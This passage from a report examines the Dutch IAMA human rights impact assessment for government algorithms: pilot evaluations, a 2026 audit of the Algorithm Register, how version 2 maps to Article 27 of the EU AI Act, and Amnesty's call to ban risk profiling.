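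This is a real benefit, but the evidence for it comes from the organisations' own accounts, and the researchers did not observe the sessions. It also mainly helps the people who took part. A council member or citizen who wants to know why the city accepted a certain risk has only the document, and six of these ten documents would often have been little help.

Blijden and colleagues emphasise that the percentages, which come from ten forms supplied by five volunteers, are not reliable evidence about IAMAs in general. They suspect that organisations interested in the subject or confident in their own work were more likely to respond. If so, the typical IAMA may be worse than these ten.

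### Two cases from the legal sector

Muis's 2024 slides for the Council of Europe, *FRAIA*, summarise two assessments of algorithms that help people get legal aid or help courts prepare cases.

One algorithm matches people who need legal aid with lawyers and mediators. It was still in development and could affect equality and access to legal aid, but people could look for help in other ways. The other algorithm helps paralegals prepare cases for a judge. It was in a pilot phase and could affect privacy, but the process was clear and people kept a major role in it. The conclusion for both was "low risk".

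Both conclusions depend on circumstances that can change. If the matching tool works well, the legal aid service may close the other routes to save money, and people it serves badly would then have no alternative. Paralegals under time pressure may stop checking the tool's work. The slides give no conditions or date for reassessing the algorithms.

Muis also reported that over 20 Dutch government organisations had adopted the IAMA as a standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms, but she did not list them. The figure may reflect policy more than routine use, since none of the five organisations in the later evaluation had a standard process for handling IAMAs yet, although several were setting one up. Most of the five said they had no clear rule for when to start an IAMA.

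### Accountability after the sessions

In the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, Muis, Straatman and Bart Kamphorst used the same 15 pilots to advise practitioners, particularly moderators, on running an assessment, according to Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School*. Because the article draws on the same pilots, it is not a second body of evidence. It also calls for an informal community in which users exchange tips. This fits a later finding by Blijden and colleagues that organisations wanted to learn from each other's IAMAs but were very reluctant to share their own.

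In the government interview, Straatman said the IAMA often remains a one-off exercise. She gave Rotterdam as a better example. The city does a preliminary scan of every algorithm to decide whether it needs an IAMA, and someone must sign off on the results and be accountable for them.

An algorithm, or the people and circumstances around it, can also change after the sign-off. In *AI auditing through performance appraisals* (2025), Kamphorst, Muis, Straatman and Schäfer propose that organisations review an AI system periodically, much as they review an employee. They developed the idea with two Dutch supervisory authorities, one for food and consumer products and the other for digital infrastructure, which also funded the work. They suggest using appraisals and personnel files to keep a record of the system over time, because organisations already know how to use them.

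Utrecht University describes the review as a questionnaire in four sections. The organisation records whether the system's tasks or code have changed, what mistakes it has made, who is responsible for it and what could be improved. It also checks whether anyone dealt with the problems from the previous review. Muis compared existing tests for choosing an AI system to a job interview, and said that organisations do not monitor the system once they have it. That is probably too sweeping, but the IAMA has this weakness too. Part 3, which includes questions about monitoring, had the best answers in the evaluation, but an organisation that plans its monitoring well may still not do it.

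The appraisal is a proposal, and the article includes an invitation to examine whether it is viable. It would share a weakness with the IAMA if the department that depends on the system were its only reviewer. A supervisory authority could reduce this risk by requesting and checking the file.

Public bodies can also account for their algorithms by describing them on a public website, the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Muis, Schäfer and Straatman (2024) examined the register in a conference paper, *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects*, and wrote of its "flawed promise of transparency". The completed IAMAs suggest one way the register can fall short. Several teams answered the question about communication only by saying that they would publish the algorithm there, but a person who gets an unexpected home visit is unlikely to search a government database for the reason.

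In her Council of Europe slides, Muis presented the IAMA as one of several measures. She also wanted well-informed lawmakers, responsible organisations, and inspectorates, laboratories and trusted third parties that can check the results.

### Has an IAMA changed or stopped a project?

The clearest example of a change concerns the cars that scan number plates to check parking. Van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, a Data School booklet that Muis helped to edit, report that an IAMA led one municipality to take several measures. They describe only one in detail, which concerns privacy. The municipality did a DPIA, and it cannot link a scanned plate to a person. A DPIA is a separate assessment, so it is hard to say how much the IAMA added. The cars still disadvantaged drivers with a disabled person's parking card, and a misread plate could still lead to a fine for the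 wrong person.

The booklet also describes a project that ended, though it does not credit an IAMA with ending it. From March 2022 to March 2024, a municipality used AI to detect violence on street cameras in its nightlife area. The supplier considered the system accurate because it classified most of the millions of video frames correctly, but nearly all of those frames showed no violence. The officers cared about how often an alarm was real. So many alarms were false that they took the system less and less seriously, and the municipality gave it up. A team working through Part 2 beforehand might have noticed the problem with the supplier's measure, which the municipality instead learned about by using the system for two years.

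In some pilots, the discussion uncovered ethical objections serious enough that the team had to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake. Straatman and colleagues do not report what those people decided. The slides list no changes in the two legal-sector cases.

Blijden and colleagues' list of interview questions included whether the organisation had ever done an IAMA and then concluded that it could not use the algorithm. Their report does not give the answers.

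None of these sources documents an IAMA stopping a project, but this is only weak evidence that it never happens. Organisations volunteered the cases in both studies, and one that had abandoned an embarrassing algorithm would have had little reason to offer it. Most of the pilots also came too late to prevent much, because the organisation had already paid for the algorithm or built its work around it. A better test would follow projects from the first proposal, record what each team planned before its IAMA, and compare that with what the organisation was using a year later.

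## Dutch policy and Article 27 of the EU AI Act

No Dutch law requires a public body to carry out an IAMA. The House of Representatives has asked for such a duty since 2022, and the government has promised to move towards a similar one. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for certain AI systems from December 2027. Public bodies can use the IAMA to prepare a FRIA, but the Act does not require them to.

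### What the Netherlands has adopted

The IAMA began in 2021 as a non-binding aid. In 2022 the House passed a motion by Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks and Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66, asking the government to make an IAMA compulsory before a public body uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. According to Blijden and colleagues, the House passed another motion in 2023, asking the government to require an IAMA and an entry in the Algorithm Register for all of central government's high-risk algorithms.

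Dutch motions put political pressure on the government but do not create legal duties for public bodies. The 2022 motion was also narrower than Muis suggested that November, when she told the Centre for Digital Humanities that it covered all government algorithms.

Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, responded cautiously in a letter of 4 July 2022, repeating a promise to find out whether the IAMA could become compulsory (Interior Ministry, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). In a letter of 7 October with the same title, she wrote that the IAMA "or a similar instrument" would become more binding in time. She also planned to ask about 20 public bodies to try it, and 15 pilots followed. In a Senate debate on 21 March 2023, she promised that government would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of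 its use of AI.

Central government organisations had made a more specific commitment in 2022, agreeing to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems using the IAMA or a comparable instrument. A later state secretary, Eddie van Marum, described this to the Senate in the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The commitment does not cover systems already in use, algorithms that are not AI, or any municipalities or provinces. Organisations can also comply without using the IAMA. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, for example, has developed its own AI Impact Assessment.

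The promise to the Senate is therefore only partly fulfilled. Central government has agreed to assess new high-risk AI, but the ministry relies on encouragement to get assessments repeated and published. Van Marum wrote in December 2025 that the ministry recommends the IAMA through the Algorithm Framework and encourages organisations to publish the results through the Algorithm Register. He was exploring whether to make a human rights assessment more binding for specific types of algorithm, and promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026. Even if the answer is yes, the IAMA itself might not become compulsory, because he referred to human rights assessments in general.

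In January 2023, the ministry issued a guide to doing an IAMA and a DPIA together. It announced an update of the guide and an online IAMA form in a 2026 annex on algorithms that select people or files for checks (*Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*). Where possible, the form will share answers with the DPIA form and the EU's FRIA template so that officials do not have to write them twice.

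### What government auditors found in October 2026

The government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, examined the Algorithm Framework at eight national organisations, including the tax authority, the benefits agency UWV and the Child Care and Protection Board. At six of them, the framework was largely unknown before the audit. Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, reported the results in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) and concluded that the framework existed mostly on paper.

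Staff who build and manage algorithms found the framework too complex and hard to use. It also focuses on AI and gives less attention to other algorithms, such as those for automated risk selection. Only three of the eight organisations could largely show that their algorithm complied with privacy law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, a team doing an IAMA would struggle with the effectiveness test in Part 4. The auditors proposed a decision tree that would direct officials to the requirements for their type of algorithm and its current phase.

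In a separate study, the auditors read 37 entries in the Algorithm Register from ten national organisations. The organisations had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the publication standard. Under "considerations", they listed almost only advantages. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries, and two thirds left the field for impact assessments empty. An organisation may have done an assessment without mentioning it, but a citizen who consults the register cannot tell, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing.

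Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering purchased algorithms, and two called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should make the entry, so the auditors advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines. One organisation assigned responsibilities separately for each algorithm. This takes more work, but it is useful because it makes someone accountable for the register entry and any eventual assessment.

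The auditors studied only national bodies. According to Gemeente.nu, the findings are also relevant to municipalities, because they use the same framework and register and often buy their software. The findings also matter for the FRIA, which the user of a system has to carry out even if another organisation built it, because a city that does not know it has bought a high-risk AI system will not assess it.

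### Who has to do a FRIA, and from when

Article 27 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on *providers*, which develop the systems and put them on the market. The European Commission's *Article 27*, its online edition of the provision, has two groups of deployers:

- **Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services.** They must do a FRIA for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain systems for education, employment and law enforcement. The exception is critical infrastructure, such as systems that help to manage road traffic or the water supply.
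- **Any organisation that uses certain financial systems.** As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains, these systems evaluate people's creditworthiness, or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A commercial bank can therefore have to do a FRIA even though it provides no public service.

Recital 96, part of the Act's introductory explanation, links public services provided by private organisations to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to allocate social housing could fall under this description.

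As enacted in 2024, Article 27 requires the deployer to complete the assessment before using a system for the first time. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, but it has to update the information if something relevant changes. After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, which regulates these systems, of the results. The EU's AI Office is responsible for developing a template questionnaire for this purpose. In its 2026 annex, the Dutch ministry expected the template around the middle of that year, several months after version 2 of the IAMA appeared.

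The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The EU published this amending law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk AI, including Article 27, apply to the systems in Annex III from **2 December 2027**. Blijden and colleagues' evaluation and Van Marum's letter to the Senate predate the change and give August 2026 as the start date.

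According to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026), the Dutch Data Protection Authority wants organisations to start now to list the systems that the duty will cover and to practise for it. They can also join a national pilot. The advice is sensible given the audit findings, because an organisation may need much of the extra 16 months just to find out which AI systems it has bought.

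### How version 2 matches Article 27

In version 2, Gerards and colleagues mark the questions that correspond to Article 27 with an icon. They describe the IAMA as an instrument for carrying out the legal duty. Their explanatory document links the requirements to groups of questions, and the table shows the best-fitting questions in those groups for each requirement.

| What the deployer must describe under Article 27 | Questions in version 2 |
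|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | 1.1.2 on the goal; 3.1.1 on the process and resulting decisions |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | 3.1.2 and 3.1.3 |
| (c) The categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect | 3.5.1 |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, considering the provider's information | 3.5.2 |
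| (e) How people will oversee the system, following the instructions for use | 3.2.1 and 3.2.2 |
| (f) What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | 3.4.1 to 3.4.3 |

The IAMA's questions closely match the six elements in Article 27, and nearly all of the matching questions are in Part 3. A team could cover the six elements by answering 11 of the 68 questions. Its answers would describe how the organisation uses the system, whom this may harm and what happens if it does. Article 27 also requires deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights as a whole, so they should connect these harms to particular rights, as teams do in Part 4 of the IAMA. But the six elements include no method for rating how serious an infringement is.

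The IAMA goes further than Article 27, which takes the system's intended purpose as given. An IAMA team first has to explain what problem the organisation wants to solve. It also considers the legal basis, milder alternatives and the balance of interests, and has to send a project that fails the rights test back to the design stage. Article 27 has no equivalent instruction. Other laws may still forbid the use, but a deployer could complete the six descriptions Article 27 requires without asking whether it should use the system at all.

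The IAMA also covers *impactful algorithms* that are not AI. The Dutch government uses this term for algorithms that have direct legal effects or influence how government categorises a person or group. A fraud check with hand-written rules can qualify, but it is probably not an AI system under the Act, so a city that uses one has no duty to do a FRIA. An organisation that replaced the IAMA with only a FRIA would miss such algorithms.

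The FRIA is stronger than the IAMA in one respect, because the regulator receives the results under Article 27, while the IAMA's instructions let an organisation keep its completed form to itself. Notifying the regulator does not mean that it has approved the assessment, and it might not examine every file. But it can notice when an agency reports no risks for a system that decides who receives help. This partly addresses the problem that organisations using the IAMA judge their own projects.

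Completing an IAMA does not meet all of the Act's requirements. In question 4.2.1, the team determines whether the algorithm is a high-risk AI system. If it is, the team has to check the other requirements separately. Blijden and colleagues wrote that organisations could use the IAMA for a FRIA "in adapted form". Version 2 includes much of that adaptation, but its questions may have to change again to fit the AI Office's template.

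### Did the IAMA become part of the Act?

In autumn 2022 Muis and Schäfer presented the IAMA at the European Parliament, at an event where the Greens collected ideas for the negotiations on the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament for GroenLinks, invited them to explain how Dutch organisations used it. Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that the IAMA's success in the Netherlands gave the Greens more negotiating power. She added that it would be great "if our Impact Assessment were used in the AI Act".

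Her speaker biography goes further and describes the IAMA as "included" in the Act as Article 27. Read literally, this is wrong, because Article 27 neither names the IAMA nor adopts its questions. It lists six elements that an assessment must include and leaves the questionnaire to the AI Office. Just after the Act became law, the legal scholar Mantelero (2024) was still proposing key elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Muis and her co-authors also had to bring the IAMA into line with Article 27 for version 2, which would have been unnecessary if the Act had incorporated it.

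Influence is harder to rule out, because the order of events is what one would expect if the presentation had helped. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers to do a FRIA. The European Parliament added the duty to its negotiating position in June 2023, some months after Muis and Schäfer's visit. The duty was Article 29a in the provisional text of early 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act*, 2024), and Muis's slides from July 2024 still used that number.

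But the idea was already circulating. In the same 2022 interview, Muis said the Act would probably include a human rights impact assessment. Amnesty had called for a binding one in 2021, and Van Huffelen's letter of July 2022 mentioned that the Council of Europe was discussing one for its own AI treaty. The IAMA also seems to have been less well known abroad than the biography implies. In March 2024, when the IAMA was more than two years old, Technology's Legal Edge wrote that nobody had yet produced an effective method for turning technical descriptions of high-risk systems into an analysis of fundamental rights.

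The IAMA may well have helped the Greens argue that public bodies could manage such an assessment. Evidence that it shaped the text of Article 27 would have to come from drafts, amendments or negotiators' testimony, and the public statements by Muis and the Data School include none of these.

Muis took a more modest view in her 2024 slides, which present the IAMA as only one measure alongside informed lawmakers and outside checks. She named Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy as other countries that use it, but gave no details. The obstacles she listed include a lack of knowledge, gaps in responsibility, the definition of a high-risk algorithm and the time an assessment takes. The 2026 audit supports at least the first two, since most of the organisations hardly knew the framework and some could not say who should register a purchased algorithm.

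### Banning systems instead of assessing them

In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on the government's use of risk-profiling algorithms, which estimate how likely people are to break a rule or cause a problem. It wants public bodies to stop using them immediately, without waiting for a law. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, reports that there is remarkably little evidence that these algorithms work.

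Amnesty and the government have disagreed about this before. After the childcare benefits scandal, Amnesty asked for a compulsory human rights assessment and a ban on algorithms that keep learning while government uses them for decisions with legal effects or a large impact. In her July 2022 letter, Van Huffelen preferred existing legal safeguards, new rules and careful testing before use. She accepted that a ban could be right in certain cases, such as social scoring, in which a government rates citizens' trustworthiness by their behaviour. The AI Act now prohibits harmful forms of social scoring.

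Experience with the IAMA gives Amnesty's position some support. An assessment leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the system, and teams in the 2026 evaluation often failed to finish the necessity test. The auditors found suitable indicators for only two algorithms. If an agency cannot measure whether its profile works, it has no sound basis to claim that the benefits justify investigating innocent people. A ban would protect those people even if the agency's team were careless or had no human rights lawyer.

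Defenders of assessment can reply that an agency without an algorithm still has to choose whom to check, and that officials can discriminate too. The ministry's 2026 annex describes the Selectivity Scan, a tool that can detect unequal treatment by staff as well as by an algorithm. The CPB (a government economic research institute) developed it with Statistics Netherlands and UWV. The tool links UWV's selections to sensitive data held by Statistics Netherlands, such as people's migration background, without showing UWV those data. A ban might therefore replace a bias the agency can measure and correct with one it has never examined. Random selection would avoid this, but it would usually find fewer errors for the same number of investigations.

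Impact assessments are also compatible with bans. Part 1 of the IAMA excludes AI systems that the Act prohibits. The 2026 amendments prohibit more practices from 2 December 2026, so teams should check the current law as well as the examples in the explanatory document. The effectiveness test can also lead a team to reject a system that the Act allows. If the evidence for risk profiling is as weak as Amnesty maintains, a team that applied the test honestly would have to reject most profiles that seriously infringe people's rights.

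This reply depends on someone doing the assessment and acting on a negative answer. The Netherlands does not yet guarantee either. Many risk-selection algorithms follow hand-written rules, so Article 27 will probably not cover them, and the IAMA remains voluntary. It would be reasonable to make agencies suspend profiles with serious consequences until they can show that the profiles work and do not discriminate. This would be less strict than the permanent ban Amnesty wants, but considerably stricter than current Dutch policy.
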